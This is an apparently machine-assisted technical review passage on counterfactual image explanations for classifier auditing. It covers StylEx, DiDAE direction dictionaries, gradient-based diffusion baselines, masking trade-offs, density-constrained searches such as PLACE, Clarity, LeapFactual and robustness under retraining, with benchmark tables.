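In 2024, Lang and others applied StylEx to photographs of the retina and the outer eye and to chest X-rays. They used the attributes it found to suggest hypotheses for experts to examine. The review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* notes that the method is not designed to infer causes and that social and cultural biases can complicate the results.

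### DiDAE and its dictionaries of directions

Unlike StylEx, which needs a new generator for each classifier, the disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE) reuses one generator for many classifiers. Bender and Morik presented a first version in January 2026, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* extended it in October.

DiDAE's encoder is a foundation model, a large network pretrained for general use, such as CLIP. The encoder stays frozen while a diffusion model, the decoder, learns to turn its representation z back into an image. To edit a photograph, DiDAE finds the noise from which the decoder would reproduce it. The default procedure stores this noise for every denoising step, so decoding it with an unchanged z returns the photograph almost exactly. Decoding the same noise with an edited z gives the counterfactual. The stored noise preserves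 details such as pose and texture, but it can also hold so much of the picture that the edit has little effect.

A dictionary supplies the directions, which the researchers call atoms. Each atom vₖ has a coefficient cₖ, which measures how strongly the atom is present in the image. Changing the coefficient to cₖ′ gives

z′ = z + (cₖ′ − cₖ)vₖ.

The researchers built dictionaries in three ways:

- **Procrustes alignment** uses labelled attributes. Let Z hold the centred representations of the training images and S their labels. The method finds perpendicular unit directions Ω that minimise ‖ZΩ − S‖², so that each coefficient follows one label as closely as possible. If the singular value decomposition of ZᵀS is UΣVᵀ, the solution is Ω = UVᵀ.
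- **Singular value decomposition (SVD)** of Z needs no labels and returns perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance.
- **A sparse autoencoder** learns more directions than z has coordinates, but uses only a few of them for any one image. For natural images, the researchers took a public dictionary with 6,144 atoms for CLIP's 768 coordinates.

The synthetic data set Square shows the weakness of SVD. Each image contains a small square on a plain background. The square's position and brightness vary, as does the background's brightness. SVD found separate directions for the two brightnesses, but mixed horizontal and vertical position in two others. The same ambiguity under rotation affects unsupervised latent factors.

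The sparse autoencoder passed a harder test on images that each showed a few of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. The encoder's output had only 512 coordinates, so the numbers could not all have mutually perpendicular directions. In the examples shown, switching off one atom removed the corresponding number and left the others in place.

#### Limiting each edit to the observed range

DiDAE records each coefficient's lowest and highest values over a validation set and moves the edited coefficient to one of these limits. For example, if an atom's coefficient ranges from −0.5 to 2 and equals 0.3 in the photograph, an edit changes it to −0.5 or 2.

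Bender and Morik had used two other rules. The first reversed the sign of the coefficient, which in this example gives −0.3 and may be too small a change to see. The second moved far enough to reverse the sign of the score from a linear approximation to the classifier. If that score is 1 and the direction changes it by 0.01 per unit, the step is 200 units long and ends far outside the data.

The new rule prevents such steps, but it limits only one coefficient. High values for "beard" and "lipstick" may each occur in the data but never together. The rule also moves the coefficient to its limit even when a smaller change would change the decision.

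#### Counting verified flips

Decoding an edit for every atom in every image would be slow, so DiDAE first uses lasso regression to select candidates. Let yᵢ be the margin by which the classifier prefers one class to the other in image i, and let aᵢ hold the image's projections onto the atoms. The regression chooses β and b to minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ (βᵀaᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖β‖₁.

The penalty on β makes most of its entries exactly zero, and the atoms with nonzero entries become the candidates. The result is a linear probe, P(z) = wᵀz + b, that approximates the classifier. For each image and candidate, the ranking proceeds as follows:

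1. Move the coefficient to the limit that brings the probe's score closer to zero.
2. Discard the edit if it is too short to change the sign of the score. This requires a step of at least |P(z)/(wᵀvₖ)|.
3. Decode the edited representation and run the real classifier on the image.
4. Encode the new image and check that the coefficient has moved in the requested direction.
5. Count a verified flip if the real classifier has changed its decision and the coefficient has moved as intended.

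For example, if the probe's score is 1.2 and the atom lowers it by 0.4 per unit, the edit needs at least 3 units. If the observed range allows only 2, DiDAE skips the atom. On one data set, the range was often too narrow for a single-atom edit, so the researchers edited atoms in pairs, lowering one coefficient and raising the other.

Checking the decoded images can change the ranking considerably. In a test on fireboats and lifeboats, the researchers selected training images so that a jet of water almost always indicated a fireboat. The atom for water jets changed the probe's decision 444 times and produced 92 verified flips. Another atom, automatically named "hertfordshire", would have ranked second based on the probe alone, with 309 changed decisions, but it produced only four verified flips.

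Other researchers edit an internal representation without decoding it into an image. *Why Fake?* (2026) selects concepts in a deepfake detector by their sensitivity scores, then moves the latent representation along their directions to see whether the prediction flips. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) replaces parts of a photograph's representation inside the classifier. Replacing the representation of a road with that of a building changed the prediction from "driveway" to "apartment building". Skipping the decoder avoids its errors, but it leaves no altered image for a person to check, and the edited representation may not correspond to any real image.

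DiDAE's verification is also incomplete, because encoding the new image confirms that the chosen coefficient changed but not that the others stayed the same. The lasso step loses part of the advantage over gradients. If the classifier responds to an atom only beyond a threshold that few images reach, the linear probe may give that atom a weight of zero, and DiDAE will never test it. When two atoms usually occur together, the lasso may keep one and drop the other.

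### The benchmark against gradient searches

The researchers compared DiDAE with four diffusion methods that follow the classifier's gradient: DiME, ACE, FastDiME and SCE. They used three tasks, each with a spurious cue planted in the training set. The tasks were to recognise the brightness of the square in Square, where the cue was background brightness; blond hair in CelebA, where it was gender; and tumours in tissue images, where it was the hospital. The cue matched the label in 98% of training images for Square and CelebA, and in all of them for the tissue images.

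The main measure, Gain, tests whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A teacher classifies each counterfactual by whether it changed the real class feature or only a spurious one. In the main comparison, the teacher was an oracle trained on data without the planted cue. Counterfactuals that changed only a spurious feature are added to the training set with their original labels, and the classifier is trained further. Accuracy is averaged over all combinations of class and spurious cue, so that rare combinations count as much as common ones. Gain is the percentage of the classifier's error that the repair removes, so an improvement in accuracy from 50% to 75% is a Gain of 50.

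| Method | Gain, Square | Gain, blond hair | Gain, tumours | Counterfactuals per second, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 69.1 | 16.0 | −3.9 | 0.03 |
| ACE | 38.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 0.03 |
| FastDiME | 66.3 | 13.1 | 15.3 | 2.4 |
| SCE | 90.6 | 23.4 | 22.2 | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 77.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 47.8 |

SCE performs clearly better on Square, where the relevant square and the misleading background occupy separate regions. This layout suits SCE, which masks regions of the image to make its changes sparse and varied. SCE also changed the decision more reliably on faces. An independently trained imitation of the classifier confirmed the change for 96.5% of SCE's images and 58.9% of DiDAE's. However, many of SCE's face images contained mask-like shapes and textures that do not occur in real faces, and such patterns can fool both the classifier and its imitation.

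DiDAE's higher Gain on blond hair is harder to interpret because its dictionary consisted of two directions fitted to the labels for blond hair and gender, so it had a direction for the spurious cue from the start. Labels also helped on Square, where the encoder had learned to predict the true brightnesses and positions. The tumour dictionary used no labels, but DiDAE's Gain there varied by about 10 points between runs, and the researchers ran SCE only once.

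The result also depends on how DiDAE recovers the noise for a photograph, which is separate from the choice of directions. In Bender and Morik's version, SCE was slightly ahead on both Square and blond hair. In a later test with one random seed, the new noise procedure raised DiDAE's Gain on blond hair from 21.3 to 32.7 but lowered it on Square from 88.6 to 79.2.

The difference in speed is much clearer. DiDAE was about 2,400 times as fast as SCE on Square and 17 times as fast on the tissue images. FastDiME was slightly faster than DiDAE on the tissue images. DiDAE makes one edit and decodes it, while SCE takes many gradient steps through a diffusion model. These times exclude training the generator, which all the methods need.

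In another experiment, the researchers removed the spurious direction from the encoder's representation and retrained a linear classifier on what remained. The Gain was 53.4 on Square and 22.6 on blond hair, compared with 84.7 and 70.6 when they repaired the same kind of classifier with counterfactuals. They attribute the difference to redundancy, because a foundation model can store the same concept in several directions. If so, a mask that fixes only one of them would leave the attribute free to change through the others.

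### The freight-car classifier

The most realistic test in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* used a classifier trained to separate freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet images with no planted cue. The classifier used features from the foundation model DINOv3, while the dictionary was based on a CLIP encoder, so DiDAE did not need access to the classifier's own representation.

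Sorting the atoms by how strongly the images activated them put "trains" first, which describes the data set but does not help explain how the classifier tells the two kinds of train apart. When DiDAE ranked the atoms by verified flips, only four had any. The top atom, "bin", changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. Railway tracks came second with 40 verified flips, and graffiti came third. Earlier research had reported graffiti as a spurious cue for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding.

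The counterfactuals also showed that the label "tracks" was inexact, because the atom represented a view straight down a receding railway line. Adding the atom often removed the train, and the classifier then labelled the empty track a freight car. This error shows a weakness in the classifier, but the edit changed most of the scene, so it does not isolate the effect of the rails.

After one round of repair, average accuracy over the four combinations of class and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6. The original classifier misclassified one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting just the freight car error would raise the four-group average by 0.9 points, more than the reported improvement of 0.8 points.

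The paper's first author acted as the teacher in this test, comparing images from before and after each edit to decide which directions were spurious. They also did this for the fireboats, where the researchers had planted the cue themselves. Someone who did not know the method or the expected answer might have judged the directions differently. The researchers propose a blinded human study of unfiltered counterfactuals for future work.

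Judging directions takes less work than judging images, because one decision applies to every counterfactual along that direction. Labelling whole directions in the main benchmark gave a Gain of 80.1 on Square, compared with 79.2 with the oracle. On blond hair, the Gain fell from 32.7 to 20.9 because the directions were less cleanly separated.

### Showing the top directions or fixing them

StylEx and DiDAE show a person the most influential directions and let that person judge them. The Fisher masks of Rodríguez and colleagues instead hold the top factors fixed, on the assumption that they probably carry the labelled attribute.

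DiDAE's tests show how unreliable that assumption can be. For freight cars, the legitimate cue ranked first and the two spurious cues ranked second and third. A mask that fixed the top three directions would have hidden the tracks and the graffiti along with the car body. For fireboats, the planted water jet ranked first. In the test with three-digit numbers, the number that defined the class and the planted spurious number were the top two. Crocodiles and lizards were the only case in which all the directions for the animals ranked above those for the background.

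These examples somewhat favour the critics of masking, since the researchers planted two of the cues and made them strong. Still, a direction's rank measures how much the classifier relies on it, not whether that reliance is justified. The two approaches could be combined. A person could label the top directions once, and a later search could hold constant only the ones they considered legitimate. The search could then change the tracks but not the car body.

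### Importance scores from finished counterfactuals

Goldwasser and Hooker, in their April 2025 preprint, rank attributes without editing them one at a time. They first make a counterfactual x′ by any method, then measure which labelled attributes changed. For attribute a, a separate model gₐ predicts the attribute in both images, and the importance score is

φₐ = (gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)) / diam(Yₐ),

where diam(Yₐ) is the range of possible values, or 1 for a yes-or-no attribute. If the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the score is −0.7.

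To describe the classifier as a whole, the method adds up each direction's scores over many images, after reversing the sign for images that started in the positive class. Suppose "male" is the positive class. Lipstick scores −0.7 in a counterfactual that turns a face from "female" to "male", and 0.6 in one that turns a face from "male" to "female". The second score becomes −0.6. Without the reversal, the two scores would nearly cancel, even though both link less lipstick to "male".

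Goldwasser and Hooker studied three CelebA classifiers, which predicted youth, attractiveness and gender. For each classifier, they averaged 100 counterfactuals and scored 26 attributes. Lipstick and heavy make-up were among the top attributes for all three. The attribute models took little compute to train because they were linear models in the generator's latent space.

These scores measure what changed in the image, which may differ from what changed the decision. If the generator adds make-up whenever it makes a face look younger, make-up will score highly even if the classifier ignores it. Editing make-up alone and running the classifier again would show whether it affects the decision. The scores also cover only labelled attributes. CelebA has no label for hair length, so when a gender counterfactual shortened the hair, the change appeared in the scores as a loss of wavy hair.

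Goldwasser and Hooker suggest also using the attribute directions during the search. The search would project each gradient step onto the space spanned by those directions, so the labelled attributes could account for the entire change. However, it could not reveal a cue that nobody had labelled.

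## What constraints cost in validity, proximity and plausibility

Fixing factors, reweighting them and allowing only labelled directions all steer the search away from the shortest route to a different decision. The resulting counterfactual may be more informative, but it usually lies further from the original in latent space, and some searches never change the decision. Requiring plausible images has similar drawbacks and can also hide patterns that the classifier uses.

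### The smallest change under a mask

A mask cannot lower the minimum achievable distance between a counterfactual and the original image, because the unmasked search could reach every counterfactual open to the masked one. This holds for latent, pixel and perceptual distance, as long as both minima use the same measure. Real searches can miss their minimum, so a masked search may still end closer to the original than an unmasked one.

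If the logit is roughly linear around z, with gradient g, the extra distance follows from a short calculation. Let Δs be the required change in the logit and m the mask. The perturbation ε has to satisfy (m ∘ g)ᵀε = Δs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left-hand side is at most ‖m ∘ g‖‖ε‖ in size, so

‖ε‖ ≥ |Δs| / ‖m ∘ g‖.

A step along m ∘ g attains this minimum. Of all the ways to fix k factors, fixing those with the largest entries in g makes ‖m ∘ g‖ smallest and so raises the minimum the most.

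Suppose g = (2, 1, 0.5, 0.25) for mouth width, mouth-corner height, hair colour and glasses. The search starts at z = 0 and has to raise the logit by 2. Under a VAE's standard Gaussian prior, a step of length ‖ε‖ from the origin lowers the log density by ½‖ε‖².

| Fixed factors | Smallest latent distance | Loss in log prior density |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.4 |
| Glasses and hair colour | 0.89 | 0.4 |
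| Mouth width | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Both mouth factors | 3.58 | 6.4 |
| Both mouth factors and hair colour | 8.00 | 32 |

Holding the two weakest factors fixed barely changes the distance, while holding the two strongest fixed makes it about four times as long. In the last row, the glasses factor has to move eight standard deviations from its mean. The training data had practically no vectors there, so the decoder's output could be almost anything.

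The loss in density depends on where the factor starts. If the glasses factor started at −4, moving it by 8 would take it to 4, where the density is the same, but few images start that far out.

Fixing two randomly chosen factors requires an average distance of 1.69, less than half the distance required when both mouth factors are fixed. Sorted and random masks therefore differ in distance as well as in which factors they fix. If the masks that fix the top factors produce stranger images, the extra distance alone could be the reason.

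Softer constraints increase the distance to the counterfactual less than strict ones do. In the earlier two-factor example of a reweighted search, the shortest step had a length of 0.97 without a constraint, 2.06 with reweighting and 4 with mouth width fixed.

### Latent distance and visible change

A longer latent step does not always change the image more, because some factors affect the decoder's output more than others. Suppose that changing each of the four factors above by one unit, one at a time, changes the image by pixel distances of 10, 5, 1 and 1, and that each factor affects different pixels. The shortest unmasked latent step then changes the image by 7.8. Fixing both mouth factors makes the shortest step four times as long, but it changes the image by 3.6.

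This is consistent with the rule that a mask cannot lower the minimum, because the unmasked search here minimised latent distance. It could have changed the decision with a pixel change of 3.2 if it had minimised pixel distance instead. The result differs again when changed attributes are counted, since the masks of Rodríguez and colleagues left their number almost the same.

Even when the latent edit is restricted, the decoder also changes parts of the image that the search leaves alone. Zeng and colleagues measured this with CLEAR, which normally copies all pixels outside an editable region from the photograph. Without this copying, the mean squared error outside the region was 0.011 instead of zero, and the FID for smiles rose from 2.18 to 3.52.

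### When the decision does not change

If no change to the free factors affects the classifier's output, no counterfactual is possible. More often, a valid counterfactual exists but the search stops before reaching it.

A search can fail because it limits the number of steps. The search of Rodríguez and colleagues takes 20 steps, which can move each factor by about two units. In the four-factor example, moving both hair colour and glasses by two units raises the logit by a total of 1.5. Changing the decision requires an increase of 2, so the search fails, although a valid counterfactual exists at a distance of 3.58.

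A distance penalty can also stop the search before it reaches the threshold of 0.5. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 per unit of latent change and the classification loss is −ln f. Moving factor j then reduces the classification loss by (1 − f)|gⱼ| per unit, so it is worthwhile only while this rate exceeds 0.2. The search starts at a logit of −2, or f = 0.12. If only glasses can move, the rate falls to 0.2 at f = 0.2, and the search stops there, far below the threshold. If hair colour can move too, the search continues until f = 0.6. A penalty that suits an unmasked search may therefore be too strong for a masked one.

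Zeng and colleagues' experiments with masks over image regions provide some evidence that constraints can reduce validity. CLEAR, which updates its editable region at every step, changed 99.6% of smile decisions. The flip rate fell to 93.7% when they fixed the region at its initial position. But removing a constraint can also lower the flip rate, which was 92.8% when they let the classifier's guidance alter the whole latent image. This is consistent with the minimum-distance rule, which applies to the best possible counterfactual, not to the one a particular search finds.

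Failed searches can also distort comparisons of proximity, because the hardest images are left out of the average. This is a concern with the earlier Riemannian results after 50 steps, when the flip rate was only 0.70.

### Adding a density term to the loss

Even with a linear classifier and two input variables, a counterfactual just across the decision boundary can be implausible. In an example from *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023), a gradient search changes the decision but ends away from the target class's real data. *CounterFlow* therefore sets a minimum density, as Joshi and colleagues did, but measures density within the target class. Like a mask, this condition only rules out possible counterfactuals, so it cannot reduce the smallest possible distance from the original input.

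Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, build such a condition into a method called PLACE. It uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network F that maps latent vectors to a simple distribution p₀ with a known formula. The change-of-variables rule then gives the density of any latent vector z′ in class y:

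log p(z′|y) = log p₀(F(z′)|y) + log |det ∂F/∂z′|.

The determinant corrects for how much the flow stretches or compresses space around z′. PLACE adds this density to a latent search with a plain autoencoder. On CelebA, it minimises

1000 · max(0.55 − f, 0) + ‖z′ − z‖₂ + 2 · (−log p(z′|y)) + λ · LPIPS(x, x̃).

The first term is zero once the target class reaches a probability of 0.55, slightly beyond the decision boundary. The other terms keep the counterfactual close to the original latent vector, probable within the target class, and perceptually similar to the photograph.

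Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared PLACE with REVISE and Clarity, a method that trains its own classifiers in latent space. All three changed every decision.

| | REVISE | Clarity | PLACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, log density | −135.67 | −134.11 | −120.66 |
| MNIST, L2 distance | 13.83 | 13.87 | 15.97 |
| CelebA, log density | −1909 | −2210 | −1951 |
| CelebA, L2 distance | 265.4 | 79.0 | 92.7 |
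| CelebA, LPIPS | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| CelebA, FID | 442.7 | 105.0 | 124.3 |

On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, PLACE improved the density by more than 13 but increased the distance by about 15%. This trade-off is expected, although the density comes from the same flow that PLACE optimises, and there is no separate measure of whether the digits look more realistic.

On CelebA, latent density and FID rank the three methods in opposite orders. REVISE has the best density but by far the worst images, so density is not a reliable measure of visual plausibility.

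One possible reason is that the densest point of a high-dimensional distribution is not a typical one. A draw from a standard Gaussian with 512 coordinates has a squared length of about 512, so its log density is about 256 lower than at the origin. A search can therefore raise the density by moving towards the origin, even though almost no training image has a code near it. Another possible reason is that REVISE was poorly tuned, since Clarity reports that an ensemble version of REVISE gave results on CelebA broadly similar to its own.

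The density term can also dominate the search. On MNIST, the density and decision terms both have a weight of 10, but the decision term can contribute only about 5 to the loss, while the improvement in density over the other methods lowers the loss by more than 130. A flow that models 8s well could turn a 0 into an 8 with little influence from the classifier, and the result would explain more about the flow than about the classifier.

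Any set of weights fixes the compromise between objectives in advance. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) treats plausibility, the size of the change and the effect on the classifier as separate objectives. Its method returns a Pareto front, the set of counterfactuals that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The objectives conflicted in six experiments, so the user could choose between different compromises but had to compare several images instead of one.

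### The plateau effect

Some searches end on unrealistic images because the classifier's output is flat over most of latent space and changes abruptly between the flat regions. *Clarity* (Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues, 2022) calls this the plateau effect.

One explanation for implausible counterfactuals is the way classifiers learn. Images of different classes form separate clusters in pixel space, with no training data between them. A classifier can put its boundary anywhere in the gap, and the usual training loss favors a steep change from near 0 to near 1. A VAE makes the change even steeper, because it gives most of its latent space to realistic images and compresses the gap into a thin layer. A search that crosses this layer can reach a probability of 0.99 almost at once and stop on an image that belongs to neither class.

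The loss determines whether the flat regions also prevent a search from starting. When f = 0.001, the factor f(1 − f) shrinks the gradient of the probability to about 0.001g, while the gradient of −ln f still has size (1 − f)‖g‖ = 0.999‖g‖. Cross-entropy therefore starts the search unless the logit itself is flat, but its gradient nearly vanishes once f approaches 1. PLACE's decision term depends on f directly, which may be one reason its weight on CelebA is as high as 1,000.

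Lenkiewicz and colleagues describe the plateau as lying near the decision boundary, but the curves of Theobald and colleagues are steep at the boundary and plateau on either side.

Theobald and colleagues drew these curves by moving in a straight line between the latent codes of two digits and recording the target probability. They did this for 50 classifiers trained on images and 50 trained on latent vectors. The image classifiers had much steeper curves, some with several peaks where a search could get stuck. One search from a 3 to an 8 spent more than 200 steps at such a peak and returned an unrealistic digit.

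#### Clarity's remedy

Clarity trains an ensemble of M classifiers on the latent vectors themselves and minimises

(1/M) Σₘ Lₘ(z′) + λ‖z′ − z‖₁,

where Lₘ is the classification loss of classifier m. The gradient no longer passes through the decoder, and the average over classifiers smooths out their individual errors. In the published examples, the digits are clearly more realistic than those of REVISE. Averaging 50 image classifiers gave REVISE little or no improvement, so most of the gain seems to come from training in latent space. Theobald and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not report a measure of quality.

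The loss in accuracy is small. In the shorter version that Theobald and colleagues published in 2024, Clarity's classifier reached 98% on MNIST, compared with 99% for one trained on images. They also report that Clarity is about ten times as fast as REVISE. Lenkiewicz and colleagues found Clarity slower, at 41 seconds on MNIST compared with 0.6 for REVISE, but do not explain the difference. The 41 seconds may include training the ensemble.

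The main drawback is that Clarity, like the GdVAE, cannot explain an existing image classifier, because it avoids the plateaus by replacing the classifier with one that has smoother transitions. Theobald and colleagues acknowledge that Clarity is not a tool for debugging external classifiers.

### LeapFactual and searches without gradients

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, keep the existing classifier and do without its gradient. Their method uses only the labels that the classifier assigns. A VAE encodes the images, and a flow-matching network v connects the latent vectors to Gaussian noise. For a latent vector z₁ that the classifier labels c, and a random noise vector z₀, training minimises

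E ‖ v(t, (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁, c) − (z₁ − z₀) ‖²,

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. Following v from t = 1 back to t = 0 turns a latent vector into noise, and following it forward turns noise into a latent vector. Since the network receives the class as a separate input, the noise does not have to store it. Ideally, the noise keeps only the style, such as the slant and thickness of a digit.

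An explanation consists of a series of small "leaps":

1. Encode the photograph and ask the classifier for its current label.
2. Lift the latent vector part of the way towards noise, using the current label, which removes some of the information about the class.
3. Land it again with the target label, which adds information about the target class.
4. Decode the result, ask the classifier for the new label and repeat.

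The lifting and landing steps are the same size, for example a tenth of the full distance. Once the classifier assigns the target label, both steps use that label and cancel each other out, so the image stops changing. An optional second stage, which Cao and colleagues call injection, makes the landing step slightly larger than the lifting step so the image keeps changing.

The method was tested on Morpho-MNIST, a version of MNIST with tools for measuring each digit's shape. The relative errors in the table compare each counterfactual with the reconstruction of the original digit.

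| | Gradient search | Conditional VAE | LeapFactual | LeapFactual with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target class | 82.8% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Relative error in length | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.213 | 0.273 |
| Relative error in thickness | 0.172 | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.090 |

LeapFactual had the best validity and proximity, and injection increased validity but slightly reduced proximity. Cao and colleagues attribute the failures of gradient search to vanishing gradients, but whether the search succeeds also depends on tuning. Lenkiewicz and colleagues found that REVISE, which also uses gradient search, changed every decision on MNIST.

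The method also worked with StyleGAN3 faces and CLIP, which stood in for a human judge who provides labels but no gradient. Between five and 20 leaps, the share of faces with the requested label rose from 70.6% to 99.3%, and the perceptual distance rose from 0.149 to 0.180.

On MNIST, *CounterFlow* found that LeapFactual stayed closer to the source class than its own method but had the worst FID for the target class. *CounterFlow* did not test LeapFactual on colour photographs, arguing that a VAE with a compact latent space would reconstruct them too poorly. Cao and colleagues name large latent spaces as a limitation of LeapFactual because training the flow network on them takes a lot of computation.

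#### Going beyond the classifier's boundary

Injection is meant to produce counterfactuals that actually belong to the target class, even when the classifier's decision boundary is wrong. Cao and colleagues tested this on photographs of ten types of galaxy. They generated counterfactuals for a weak classifier trained on 20% of the data, then checked them with a stronger one trained on all of it.

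The strong classifier agreed with the target label for 47% of the counterfactuals without injection and 82% after 25 injection leaps. The perceptual distance from the original roughly doubled, from 0.065 to 0.132, and the share that the weak classifier assigned to the target class fell from 98% to 96%.

Adding the injected images to the weak classifier's training set raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, while adding the ordinary counterfactuals lowered it to 79.7%. The ordinary counterfactuals may still be more useful for an audit. If the weak classifier labels a galaxy "round" and the strong one does not, the image may show where the weak classifier goes wrong. Injection keeps changing the image until both classifiers give the same label, so the explanation no longer shows the mistake.

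### What a plausible decoder can hide

Any method that shows only decoded images similarly misses how a classifier behaves on images the decoder cannot produce. Suppose two classifiers give the same output for every image the decoder can produce. Then f(D(z)) is the same function for both, so they have the same latent counterfactuals, even though they could behave completely differently on other images. For example, one might call every face with a faint checkerboard pattern "smiling". If the decoder cannot produce that pattern, no search through the decoder will reveal this weakness.

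A decoder that is better at excluding unrealistic images also hides more of these patterns, so a highly plausible counterfactual can make the classifier look better than it is.

This restriction is reasonable if the aim is to understand ordinary mistakes, because the classifier will mostly receive real photographs. A checkerboard pattern that never occurs in practice causes none of those mistakes, but a search that allows such patterns will usually find them first, because they change the decision with only a small change to the image.

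The case against this constraint is strongest when someone may attack the classifier or when conditions change after training. For example, a pattern absent from the decoder's training data may be common in images from a new camera. The decoder may also leave out small details that real photographs contain, such as the printed mark in the earlier example, which can hide even ordinary mistakes by the classifier.

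*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) prioritizes faithfulness to the classifier. Its method judges plausibility using the classifier itself. It constrains an energy, a score that is low for inputs typical of the class according to the classifier, and does not depend on a search in latent space. The counterfactuals are plausible only as far as the classifier has learned what real data look like. An implausible counterfactual is therefore evidence about the classifier, whereas in other methods it would count as a failure of the search.

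At the opposite extreme, *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) uses no classifier. It separates the factors common to two sets of medical images, such as those of healthy people and patients, from the factors specific to one set, and creates counterfactuals by swapping only the specific factors. This avoids a classifier's biases, which helps when studying a disease. But the counterfactuals explain the data rather than a classifier's decision, so they cannot be used to find those biases.

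Comparing the classifier's outputs for photographs and their reconstructions exposes part of the blind spot, but it misses patterns that are also absent from the photographs. Finding those requires a separate search in pixel space, and the results should be labelled as adversarial examples.

### Stability under retraining and noise

A counterfactual just beyond the decision boundary is close to the original image, but a small shift of the boundary can make it invalid. Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu (2025) tested this on MNIST in *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*. They generated counterfactuals for a classifier, retrained it ten times from different random starting weights, and checked whether the counterfactuals kept their labels. They did this for ones turned into eights with a two-class classifier, and for five different digits turned into eights with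 a ten-class classifier.

REVISE was compared with two methods that train a network to produce counterfactuals directly. CounteRGAN learns what to add to the image, and C3LT learns how to move the latent vector from one class to another.

| | REVISE | CounteRGAN | C3LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid at first, two classes | 100% | 15% | 65% |
| Invalid after retraining, two classes | 19.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
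| Valid at first, ten classes | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| Invalid after retraining, ten classes | 4.6% | 9.3% | 0% |

About one in five of REVISE's counterfactuals for the two-class task depended on the training run. For CounteRGAN, a tenth of the valid counterfactuals failed after retraining, which was a drop of only 1.5 percentage points because just 15% were valid to begin with. C3LT was the most stable method. The test used one simple data set and only 100 original images for REVISE, and REVISE's two-class result varied widely between the retrained classifiers.

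A search can gain stability by going further past the boundary, but with a mask it has to move further to get the same margin. In the four-factor example, a safety margin of one extra unit of logit increases the minimum distance by 0.43 with all factors free, by 1.79 with both mouth factors fixed and by 4 with hair colour fixed as well. Masked counterfactuals are therefore likely to have smaller margins if the search has to stay within the same distance.

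Sahatova and colleagues also added faint noise to the original images. REVISE still changed every decision, but its counterfactuals for nearly identical images often looked different from one another. The researchers suggest that the noise sends the search along a different gradient path to another valid counterfactual. A user who sees only one counterfactual may mistake an accidental result of the path for the reason behind the decision. Repeating the search on several slightly noisy copies would show which changes recur.
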